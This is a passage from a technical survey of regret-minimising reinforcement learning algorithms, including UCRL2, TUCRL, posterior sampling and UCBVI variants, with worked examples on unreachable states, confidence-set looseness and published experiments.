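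The adjustment applies to every swimming-left action in RiverSwim. These actions make up half of all the state-action pairs, and their imagined jumps cause most of the wasted exploration. The adjustment probably accounts for part of UCRL3's advantage in RiverSwim, but for less of it in the gridworlds, where most moves have random outcomes. It can also exclude the true transition probabilities. In mid-river, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the first five attempts to swim right all leave the swimmer in place. The rule would then limit the chance of any other outcome to 3 per cent, when it is really 40 per cent. This error lasts until the learner tries to swim right from there again and moves.

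Shrinking the confidence radii by hand is a reasonable way to build a practical learner, as long as nobody claims that UCRL2's guarantee still holds. It is a poor basis for comparing algorithms if only one of them is adjusted, or if its designer chose the scaling constant using the same river environment as the test.

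## What happens when some states cannot be reached

In a communicating MDP, UCRL2 can eventually visit every state and correct its optimistic estimates. If it can never reach a state, no observation will correct its estimates for that state, and the resulting losses can continue forever.

A weakly communicating MDP has a group of states that can all be reached from one another, plus other states that every policy eventually leaves for good. The best average reward ρ* is still the same from every state, so regret is still well defined. But a learner that starts in the group can never reach the other states, which makes the diameter D infinite. The regret bound of 34 · DS√(AT log(T/δ)) is then infinite too, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

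The span can stay small even so. Bartlett and Tewari, in *REGAL*, give an example with two states. State 1 pays 1 − α per step and leads to state 2 with probability ε, and state 2 pays 1 per step for ever. The span is α/ε, which is 1 if both numbers are 0.1, while the diameter is infinite because nothing leads back to state 1. (Their version also lets the learner stay in state 1 for ever, which strictly takes it outside the class. The span is the same without that action.)

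### A guess that no data can correct

Jaksch and colleagues acknowledged that UCRL2 cannot handle unreachable states. It assigns such a state the maximum reward and a small positive probability of being reached from every other state. Because it never rules out these transitions, it fails to identify an optimal policy.

A three-state example shows how much regret this causes. In state A, the learner can stay, for a reward of 0.8, or go to state B. B leads straight back to A, and each step of this round trip gives a reward of 0.6. The best policy is to stay in A. The third state, C, can't be reached from any state, and its only action gives zero reward and leads to A. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the learner already knows the rewards in A and B, but not the reward in C or any of the transition probabilities.

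UCRL2 has no data on C, so in its most favourable model C gives a reward of 1 per step for ever. Each action in A and B also has a probability of jumping to C equal to half its transition radius. Every policy therefore eventually reaches C in this model and has an average reward of 1, so the planner can only compare how much reward each policy loses before the jump. Staying in A loses 0.2 per step, and the round trip loses 0.4.

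The more often the learner has tried an action, the smaller the imagined chance of a jump, and the longer the imagined wait. Staying in A therefore looks worse and worse until the round trip seems the quicker way to C. The two options are equally good when the learner has stayed four times as often as it has made the round trip, because the loss per step is half as large and the chance of a jump shrinks as 1/√N. With δ = 0.05, a run could continue like this:

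| Step | Stays so far | Round trips so far | Imagined loss, staying | Imagined loss, round trips | Next episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 600,000 | 200,000 | 11.2 | 12.9 | 600,000 stays |
| 1.6 million | 1,200,000 | 200,000 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 200,000 round trips |
| 2.0 million | 1,200,000 | 400,000 | 15.6 | 18.0 | 1,200,000 stays |

The pattern then repeats with episodes twice as long. The learner spends 40 per cent of its steps on round trips and loses an average of 0.08 per step, so its regret grows in proportion to T. It loses 80,000 units between steps one million and two million, and 160,000 over the next two million.

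Narrower confidence sets do not solve the problem. In KL-UCRL and the variants with Bernstein intervals, the imagined chance of a jump shrinks roughly as 1/N. The two options then balance at two stays per round trip instead of four, so the learner would make even more round trips in the long run.

### When the learner knows the rewards

*No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (Tarbouriech, Garcelon and colleagues, 2020) studies a similar case, in which a learner repeatedly travels from a starting state to a goal and tries to keep the total cost of each trip low. If every step has the same cost, UCRL2 can treat this as an average-reward problem in which the learner receives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and returns to the start after reaching the goal.

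One example has a starting state with two actions, a goal, and a state that the learner cannot reach from the start. If the rewards are unknown, UCRL2 alternates forever between the two possible policies, because its optimistic estimate of the chance of reaching the unreachable state is sometimes higher for one action and sometimes for the other, depending on the visit counts. Starting in the unreachable state would not help, because the learner would visit it only once, and a single visit rules out almost nothing.

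The alternation stops if the learner knows that only the goal pays. The third state is then at best another stop on the way to the goal, and after a burn-in period UCRL2 settles on the better action. Tarbouriech and colleagues prove that its average-reward regret in such problems is at most

34 · D_goal · S · √( AT log(T/δ) ),

where D_goal is the expected number of steps from the worst state to the goal under the fastest policy. This holds even if the ordinary diameter is infinite, provided that some policy leads from every state to the goal. The goal always has the highest value, so the regret proof only needs to consider trips that end there.

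An unreachable state is thus harmful only if the learner's confidence intervals allow a large reward there. In the example with A, B and C, UCRL2 would stop making round trips if the reward in C were known to be zero.

### How unreachable states arise

UCRL2 needs a list of states in advance, and the simplest list often includes impossible combinations of values. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2018) illustrate this in *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* with Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. The car's position lies between −1.2 and 0.6 and its velocity between −0.07 and 0.07, so designers usually include every combination of position and velocity within those ranges in the state space.

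The car cannot reach every point in this rectangle. At the left edge, for instance, it cannot be moving to the right, because it would have had to pick up speed further left, where there is no track. At any other position, its highest possible velocity is what it reaches by accelerating fully from a standstill at the left edge. If a designer divides the rectangle into a grid to obtain a finite MDP, the cells beyond that limit are states the learner can never enter.

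A designer could remove these cells, but would first have to work out the car's dynamics, which the learner is supposed to discover. In larger problems this may be impractical or impossible.

### Probing the actions tried least

Jaksch and colleagues suggested a modification of UCRL2 in a footnote. The planner gives probability zero to every transition that the learner has not yet observed, so its model no longer includes jumps to unreachable states. To avoid missing real transitions, the learner adds a short exploration phase between episodes in which, for example, it tries the state-action pair with the fewest visits.

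The regret bounds keep the same order but gain an additive constant for all the episodes before the learner has seen every possible transition. This constant can be enormous, because a rare transition may need hundreds of probes before it is seen, and doubling the length of a run adds at most about SA episodes, and therefore at most about SA probes if each episode tries one state-action pair once.

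### Limiting the span

If the learner knows an upper limit H on the span, it can reject models in which an unvisited state is too valuable. REGAL.C, a version of REGAL, considers only plausible models whose span is at most H. SCAL efficiently achieves a similar effect by clipping the planner's values.

In the three-state example, the true span is 0.8, but the most favourable model at step one million makes C worth 11.2 more than A. If the span is limited to H, a possible jump can raise an action's average reward by at most H times the imagined chance of the jump. This soon becomes too little to offset the 0.2 per step that the round trip loses compared with staying. With H = 1, a planner needs to have made about 4,200 round trips to reject further ones at step one million, which loses about 1,700 units of reward. With a more cautious guess of H = 5, it needs about 64,000 and loses about 25,000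 units.

Bartlett and Tewari also proposed REGAL.D, which subtracts a penalty for a large span and needs no limit on the span. Its regret bound has an extra factor of √S, but Fruit and colleagues found an error in the proof. The proof replaces the length of a stretch of steps with an upper limit on that length. This is valid where the length increases the regret bound, but the length also appears with a minus sign, where the replacement makes the bound too small. Fruit and colleagues could not repair the proof, so REGAL.D's bound is best treated as unproven.

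### TUCRL: ignoring unvisited states most of the time

TUCRL (truncated upper-confidence reinforcement learning), the algorithm Fruit and colleagues proposed, needs no limit on the span. It separates the states the learner has visited from those it has not. At step t, a state-action pair may lead to an unvisited state in the planner's model only if

N(s, a) − 1 ≤ √( t/(SA) ).

For pairs with more visits, TUCRL sets the probability of all transitions to unvisited states to zero. The reasoning is that a transition that has not occurred in many attempts is either impossible or so rare that the learner should attend to other parts of the environment first. Since the threshold rises with t, TUCRL reconsiders each excluded transition from time to time. An episode also ends as soon as the learner enters a new state.

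In the three-state example, the threshold at step one million is 408. If the learner has made 409 round trips by then, TUCRL is about to allow a jump to C from the round trips again. It then makes round trips until their number doubles to 818, and the next episode of round trips comes only at about step four million. By then, TUCRL has lost about 330 units of reward to round trips, compared with about 320,000 for UCRL2.

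Excluding transitions could make the planner too pessimistic, since some of them may be possible. Fruit and colleagues show that this problem is temporary. Let D_C be the diameter of the reachable part, and suppose every state-action pair in the visited states is above the threshold. Late enough in the run, the confidence intervals limit the total probability of moving to any unvisited state to less than 1/D_C per step. Reaching such a state would then take more than D_C steps on average, which is impossible for a state in the reachable part. The learner must therefore have visited every reachable state already, so the excluded transitions are impossible. If some pair is still below the threshold, the planner's model can include a transition to an unvisited state with reward 1 at every step, and the predicted average reward is again at least about as high as ρ*.

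With probability at least 1 − δ, TUCRL's regret is of order

D_C · √( Γ_C S_C AT · log(SAT/δ) ) + D_C² · S³A · log²(SAT/δ),

where S_C is the number of reachable states and Γ_C is the largest number of next states that any action in them can lead to. The unreachable states affect the main term only through the logarithm, but they count fully towards the S³ in the second term. With the constant from the proof, the second term alone exceeds T for the first 14 million steps in the three-state example. The guarantee also requires the learner to start in the reachable part, as it does in any task that keeps returning to a fixed start.

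The bounds for the later algorithms PMEVI-DT and FOCUS avoid the diameter altogether.

### Experiments with taxis and three states

Fruit and colleagues tested the algorithms on Taxi, a standard problem in which a taxi collects a passenger and drives to a destination. Its 500 states are all the combinations of taxi position, passenger position and destination, and the learner can never reach 100 of them. The results are averages over 20 runs. Fruit and colleagues multiplied all confidence intervals by 0.01, so none of the proven guarantees strictly applies.

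With the 100 unreachable states included, UCRL2's regret grew linearly, while TUCRL learned. The version of UCRL2 in this test used a separate Bernstein-type interval for each next state, so the wide L1 sets cannot explain the failure. When Fruit and colleagues removed the unreachable states, UCRL2 learned and did slightly better than TUCRL, probably because TUCRL starts with wider confidence sets. SCAL, which was given a limit on the span, also did better than TUCRL.

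Another experiment used a small environment with three states, one of them unreachable, and only two policies, with the confidence intervals multiplied by 0.05. SCAL's regret appeared to grow logarithmically. TUCRL's regret grew roughly as √T, with sudden jumps that became rarer over time. Each jump came from an episode in which TUCRL again allowed transitions to the unreachable state. In another version, the third state was reachable with a probability of 0.005 but not worth visiting. TUCRL had lower regret than UCRL2 there because it spent less effort trying to reach that state.

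### Why logarithmic regret is out of reach

TUCRL's jumps never stop, so its regret does not become logarithmic in these environments. Fruit and colleagues prove that every efficient algorithm without prior knowledge has this limitation. Their example resembles the one Zamir and colleagues later used to show the effect of not knowing the span. The learner starts in state x, where action d gives a reward of 0.5 and keeps the learner in x. Action b gives no reward and leads to state y with an unknown probability ε. In y, the learner can get a reward of 1 per step. If ε is positive, b is the best action and the diameter is 1/ε. If ε is zero, y is unreachable, d is the best action and each try of b adds 0.5 to the regret.

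Until it first sees y, the learner has no evidence about which case it is in. Suppose it tries b n times in T steps when ε is zero. It would behave in exactly the same way with ε = 1/n as long as it did not reach y, and the probability of missing y in all n tries is

(1 − 1/n)ⁿ,

which is more than 1/3 for n of at least 10. In that event it loses at least T/2, so its expected regret is at least T/6.

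Regret is logarithmic when ε is zero only if n grows no faster than log T. If n is 10 · log T, the learner tries b 138 times in a million steps, which adds only 69 units of regret if y is unreachable. But if ε is 1/138, the learner misses y with probability about 37 per cent, and its expected regret is at least 183,000. Since n is of order log T, the run length at which this happens is exponential in 1/ε, and so in the diameter. An algorithm whose regret falls below T/6 after a number of steps polynomial in 1/ε must therefore try b more often, so its regret cannot be logarithmic when y is unreachable. The result still holds if the learner knows T, and if any power of log T replaces the logarithm.

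The modification with extra exploration phases shows that an algorithm that favours logarithmic regret can take very long to discover y. While y is unseen, the learner chooses d in every episode, and each episode doubles the total number of times it has chosen d. If it tries b once between episodes, it makes about log₂ T tries in T steps. With ε = 0.05, it needs 20 tries on average to reach y, which takes about a million steps. With ε = 0.01, it needs 100 tries, which takes about 10³⁰ steps.

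SCAL avoids the dilemma only because its limit H rules out values of ε between 0 and 1/H. If the true ε lies in that range, SCAL is not guaranteed to find y. Fruit and colleagues argue that, without a known limit like H, an algorithm should give up logarithmic regret in the long run to learn within a reasonable time.

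## Posterior sampling and exploration bonuses as alternatives

UCRL2 and most of its variants explore by planning for the most favourable model that their data allow. A learner can also explore without searching for that model. In posterior sampling, it draws a plausible model at random and plans for that one. With exploration bonuses, it plans with its estimated model but adds a bonus to the reward of actions it has rarely tried.

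### Drawing one model at random

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the MDPs the learner might face. As data come in, the learner uses Bayes' rule to update the prior to a posterior, which gives more weight to MDPs that fit the data better. At the start of each episode, the learner draws one MDP from the posterior and computes the best policy for it. It follows this policy until the episode ends, then updates the posterior. Posterior sampling goes back to a 1933 paper by W. R. Thompson on comparing two unknown probabilities, and Malcolm Strens applied it to MDPs in 2000.

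For transitions, the posterior is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which requires only a count for each next state. Suppose every count starts at 1, which makes all transition distributions equally likely at first. After 100 attempts to swim left in state 1 of the six-state river, the count is 101 for state 1 and still 1 for each other state. The sampled probability of a jump to state 6 averages 1/106. Swimming left would be as good as swimming right if this probability were 0.06, but only about 0.15 per cent of draws exceed that level. After the same 100 attempts, UCRL2 still allows the probability of the jump to be as high as 1.

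PSRL explores because the models it samples vary widely for actions it has rarely tried. In some of these models, swimming to the top of the river is the best policy, and the learner then keeps swimming upstream for the whole episode. If it sampled a new model at every step, it would lose this persistence. In tasks without resets, PSRL can use UCRL2's doubling rule to decide when an episode ends.

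### The 2013 comparison with UCRL2

*(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* compared PSRL with UCRL2 on a six-state RiverSwim and on random MDPs with 10 states and five actions. The table gives the total regret with and without a reset every 20 steps.

| Algorithm | Random MDPs, resets | Random MDPs, no resets | RiverSwim, resets | RiverSwim, no resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
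| PSRL | 10,400 | 7,300 | 68.8 | 106 |
| UCRL2 | 59,200 | 113,000 | 1,260 | 3,640 |
| UCRL2 divided by PSRL | 5.7 | 15 | 18 | 34 |

According to the accompanying text, these totals are for 10,000 steps and 20 simulations. The figures of 100,000 steps and 50 simulations apply only to a separate graph of the river without resets. UCRL2's regret of 3,640 is therefore for 10,000 steps, not 100,000 as stated above. It lost 0.364 per step, which is 85 per cent of what a learner that earned no reward would lose on the river used here, so UCRL2 had barely begun to exploit the reward. Such a learner would reach PSRL's total of 106 in about 250 steps.

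The random MDPs favour PSRL because they came from the same distribution PSRL used as its prior. The river is a fairer test in this respect, since it looks nothing like a typical draw from that prior. UCRL2's confidence radii also assume rewards between 0 and 1, whereas rewards in the random MDPs had no upper limit, which is how UCRL2 could lose 11.3 units per step.

### A guarantee averaged over the prior

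For tasks that restart every τ steps, PSRL's expected regret is of order τS√(AT log(SAT)). The proof resembles UCRL2's but does not rely on optimism. Given the data, the true MDP and the sampled MDP have the same distribution, so their optimal values are equal on average. The expected regret therefore equals the expected gap between the chosen policy's values in the sampled and true MDPs, which shrinks as data accumulate. Confidence sets appear only in the proof, so loose sets weaken the bound without slowing the learner.

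The PSRL theorem bounds regret averaged over MDPs drawn from the prior. If that average is B, a group of MDPs with a prior probability of 0.001 could have an average regret of up to 1,000 · B. Any single MDP, including RiverSwim, has probability zero under a Dirichlet prior, so the theorem does not bound PSRL's regret on it. UCRL2's guarantee, by contrast, covers every communicating MDP.

### Many errors in the same direction

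Osband and Van Roy (2017), in *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, argue that UCRL2 learns slowly because it lets the estimates for every state-action pair be wrong in the favourable direction at once. UCRL2 checks each pair against its own interval, so its plausible set resembles a box. At the most favourable corner of the box, every estimate is too low by the maximum amount. Independent errors are rarely all this large in the same direction, and a set that accounted for their joint probability would look more like an ellipse.

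Their simplest example has a starting state that leads to one of many other states with equal probability, and only the reward in that second state matters. Suppose there are 100 such states, each gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the learner has seen each of them ten times. The typical error in the estimate for one state is 0.16. The errors largely cancel in the average over all 100 states, where the typical error is 0.016.

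If a learner's confidence intervals allow an error of twice the typical size in every state at once, they would include an average reward of 0.82, although the data put the average within about 0.03 of 0.5. UCRL2's reward radius would be 2.4 at this point (after 2,000 steps, with δ = 0.05), so its intervals would still include an average of 1. In this example, allowing for simultaneous errors accounts for 0.32 of UCRL2's overestimate, and its wider intervals account for the other 0.18.

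Osband and Van Roy ran 1,000 episodes on environments of this kind. UCRL2's optimistic values became far too high as the number of states grew, while PSRL's sampled values stayed stable. This happened even when UCRL2 knew all the transition probabilities and had to learn only the rewards, so replacing the L1 transition set would not have fixed the problem. A similar overestimate built up over time when they lengthened the tasks. In a version with two actions, one slightly better than the other, the inflated values also led to high regret.

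They then tested how learning time grows with N on a chain of N states with tasks of N steps. They measured learning time as the number of tasks until the average regret per task fell to 0.1. Only a learner that moves right at every step receives a reward, and the number of tasks needed with inefficient exploration grows as 2^N. The tests covered chains of up to 100 states, with ten runs each and up to ten million tasks per run.

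The third algorithm in this test was Gaussian PSRL, which adds random noise to the value of each action instead of sampling a model. The known or conjectured regret bounds predict that learning time grows with the chain length N as N⁵ for UCRL2, N⁴ for Gaussian PSRL and N³ for PSRL, and the measured growth matched them closely. Doubling the length of the chain multiplies the learning time by about 32 for UCRL2 and 8 for PSRL. Both versions of PSRL found the optimal policy in every run.

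The theoretical evidence for PSRL's advantage is weaker than the experimental evidence. Osband and Van Roy state a prior-averaged regret bound of order H√(SAT) for tasks of H steps, which improves on the 2013 bound by a factor of √S. The published proof seems to have a gap. It bounds the error in the next state's expected value by its maximum over all possible value functions, but applies a result that holds only for a value function chosen in advance. That maximum is proportional to the L1 distance between the sampled and estimated distributions, which can grow as √S.

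They also suggest that an optimistic algorithm as efficient as PSRL probably could not be computed in a reasonable time, because in linear bandits optimising over an elliptical set can be NP-hard. Later work suggests otherwise, at least for worst-case rates, since PMEVI-DT and FOCUS are optimistic, efficiently computable and optimal up to logarithmic factors.

### Is optimism the problem, or loose bounds?

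Bourel and colleagues asked whether UCRL2 performs poorly because of optimism itself or because it uses optimism carelessly. Their UCRL3 supports the second explanation. Its burn-in is about a tenth of UCRL2's, even though it still allows the estimates for all state-action pairs to err in the favourable direction at once. They conclude only that optimistic algorithms can be much stronger competitors than UCRL2, not that such algorithms are the best.

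Osband and Van Roy scaled the confidence sets of several algorithms down to as little as 1 per cent of their original width. This sometimes sped up learning, but the learning time still grew at the same rate with the length of the chain, and some runs with very small sets may never have converged. UCRL3, by contrast, changes the form of UCRL2's intervals as well as their width.

In an appendix, Bourel and colleagues compared UCRL3 with an average-reward version of PSRL. This version of PSRL started with a count of 1 for each next state and a uniform prior for each mean reward.

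| Environment | PSRL's performance |
|---|---|
| RiverSwim, 6 states | Good |
| RiverSwim, more states | Falls behind UCRL3 |
| Gridworlds with 20 and 55 states | Strikingly good |
| Random, 100 states, few rewards | Competitive at first, later worse than UCRL3 |
| Random, 10 states, most rewards far from 0 | Very poor |

Bourel and colleagues conjecture that PSRL is well suited to environments with a single rewarding goal. The prior on rewards may explain why. Under a uniform prior, the sampled reward of an untried action averages 0.5. In a gridworld where every familiar action has given no reward, this strongly attracts the learner to new places. But if the familiar actions give a reward of 0.9, the sampled reward of an untried action exceeds that in only one draw in ten, and the learner may stop exploring too early.

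The same effect may have helped PSRL in the 2013 experiments. Its prior gave every action an expected reward of 1, equal to the reward at the top of the river in the usual versions. PSRL was thus optimistic about untried actions too, but a few observations were enough to correct that optimism. Osband and Van Roy found PSRL robust to large changes in the prior's transition counts and in the assumed noise of the rewards, but they did not vary the rewards' prior mean in those tests.

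Simultaneous errors remain a separate source of over-exploration even in UCRL3, and they matter more as the number of states grows. Neither set of experiments measures how much of UCRL3's remaining regret comes from these errors. PSRL's failure in a ten-state environment shows that good results on RiverSwim cannot replace a worst-case guarantee.

### A worst-case guarantee for posterior sampling

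A guarantee for every communicating MDP required a different algorithm. In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), Agrawal and Jia claimed a regret bound of order D√(SAT) for T of at least S⁵A, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of √S. They corrected the bound in *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) to order DS√(AT) up to logarithmic factors, the same as for UCRL2.

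For each state-action pair, Agrawal and Jia's algorithm draws many transition distributions from a posterior with increased variance. The number of samples is roughly proportional to S, the number of states. The algorithm then solves an extended MDP in which the learner may choose among these samples, much as UCRL2's planner chooses among all plausible distributions. Drawing many samples makes it likely that at least one is favourable enough for the optimism argument to work. Agrawal and Jia say it is unclear whether the extra samples are necessary or just help the proof.

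The 2017 version samples from the posterior only for state-action pairs with more than √(TS/A) visits, which is about 1,700 on the six-state river for a run of a million steps. For other pairs, it lowers all the estimated probabilities slightly and adds the amount removed to one next state chosen at random. The guarantee therefore does not cover the simple PSRL that did well in the experiments. The closest result for PSRL without resets is a prior-averaged bound by Ouyang and co-authors, of order span · S√(AT).

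### Adding a bonus to the reward

An exploration bonus, like the one in FOCUS, represents the uncertainty about an action as an addition to its reward. The learner then plans in a single MDP, so ordinary value iteration is enough.

The bonus can also be much smaller than the increase that UCRL2's planner allows, because it only has to cover the error in one number, the expected value of the next state. In the earlier example, with 1,000 attempts to swim right from state 2, UCRL2's planner raises this value by 3.03. If the learner knew the true bias of every state, Hoeffding's inequality with the same logarithmic term would require a bonus of 0.52. A Bernstein inequality would reduce this to 0.14, because the value of the next state varies little. In practice, the learner estimates the values and the transition probabilities from the same data, so the bonus needs further terms.

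*Exploration Bonus for Regret Minimization in Undiscounted Discrete and Continuous Markov Decision Processes* (Qian, 2018) introduced SCAL+, an algorithm that uses exploration bonuses for average reward. Like SCAL, it needs an upper limit c on the span, and this limit also bounds the effect of errors in the transition probabilities. Its regret is of order c√(ΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of next states of any action. This matches SCAL's guarantee with much less computation. If the learner does not know the span, D replaces c in the bound. For the six-state river, Bourel and colleagues calculate that the factor multiplying √(T log(T/δ)) is then 69, compared with 125 for UCRL2. With 100 states, the factors are about 6,500 and 46,400.

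### Why a better rate can mean worse performance

The best-known bonus algorithm, UCBVI, is for tasks that restart after H steps. Mohammad Azar, Ian Osband and Rémi Munos published it in 2017. It plans backwards from the last step of the task and computes the optimistic value of action a in state s as

Q_h(s, a) = min{ previous Q_h(s, a), r(s, a) + Σ p̂(s′ | s, a) · V_{h+1}(s′) + b_h(s, a) },

where V_{h+1} is the highest action value at the next step and b_h is the bonus. Taking the minimum ensures that the optimistic values never rise again. In the form that *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* gives, the simpler Hoeffding bonus is

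b = 2HL/√N, where L = log(5HSAT/δ).

On a five-state river with ten-step tasks, a million total steps and δ = 0.05, this bonus stays above 10, the maximum reward for a whole task, for the first 2,100 visits to a state-action pair. The Bernstein version replaces H in the main term with the standard deviation of the next state's value. Its regret is of order √(HSAT), which matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but only once T is at least of order H³S³A.

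A later algorithm, MVP, achieves this optimal rate for every T, whereas Chen and colleagues note that much of the earlier work proved optimal guarantees only above an enormous sample size. However, MVP's constants are much larger. *A Refined Analysis of UCBVI* tested MVP and UCBVI with Bernstein bonuses on the five-state RiverSwim. UCBVI's regret clearly levelled off, whereas MVP's showed no sign of doing so.

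In random environments with just three states and three actions, the regret of MVP and the Hoeffding version of UCBVI began to level off only in the runs of a million tasks. The Bernstein versions did much better throughout. The experimenters had removed the part of MVP's bonus that allows for unknown rewards, so having to learn the rewards does not explain its worse performance.

A rate describes how regret grows once T is large, but at practical run lengths the constants can matter more. UCBVI's good result could not have been predicted from its bound either. For a million steps on this river, the second term of the improved bound is about 4.4 billion, although the learner can lose at most a million units. Four runs on one river are too few to establish a general ranking, but they show that the algorithm with the stronger rate can learn more slowly.

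### Removing the last logarithms

In October 2026, Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, proved the first bound for fixed-length tasks whose main term has no extra logarithmic factor. Over K tasks, the expected regret of their algorithm MORE-UCBVI is of order

√(H³SAK) + H³S²A · log² K.

For large K, this bound matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The power of H is higher than in UCBVI's bound because the transition probabilities may differ at each of the H steps.

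Earlier bonuses contain a fixed factor of about √(log K), which makes them large enough to keep every value optimistic in all K tasks with high probability. The sum of the bonuses, and so the regret bound, then contains the same factor. MORE-UCBVI replaces log K in the main part of its bonus with roughly

log( HK / (SA · N · variance) ),

but never less than 1. This term shrinks as the number of visits N grows, so the logarithm disappears from the sum. The price is that some values may now be too low. Zamir and colleagues show that such a shortfall grows by a factor of at most 1 + 1/(4H) as it passes from one step of the task to the step before. Over all H steps, it can therefore at most double, and its total effect on the regret stays within the main term.

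The published constants make MORE-UCBVI unusable on small problems. On a five-state river with two actions and a million tasks of ten steps, the second part of its bonus is about 131 million divided by N, the number of visits to a state-action pair at a given step of the task. This stays above 10 until N reaches 13 million, but a million tasks allow at most a million such visits. Every value would therefore remain at its upper limit for the whole run, and the learner would have no basis for choosing one action over another. Zamir and colleagues did not try to optimise the constants and expect they could be much smaller.

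The result does not carry over directly to UCRL2's setting. The shortfall argument counts back from the end of a task, and a run without resets has no end. Fixed-length proofs also compare the learner with an optimal policy that starts each task in the same state. As Agrawal and Jia point out, without resets the optimal policy's path can be completely different from the learner's, so one bad decision can put the learner at a disadvantage for many steps. MORE-UCBVI also treats each step of a task as having its own transition probabilities, whereas UCRL2 learns a single set for the whole run. Zamir and colleagues leave the single-set case to future work, even for fixed-length tasks.

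Cutting a long run into episodes of H steps would not match UCRL2's regret of order √T. Even if the episodic guarantee allowed starting states to depend on the learner's earlier actions, planning for each episode separately could lose up to the span per episode, or span · T/H in total. With K episodes, T = HK, so the main term of the episodic regret bound is H√(SAT). Choosing H to balance these two terms gives an H of order T^(1/4) and a total regret of order T^(3/4).
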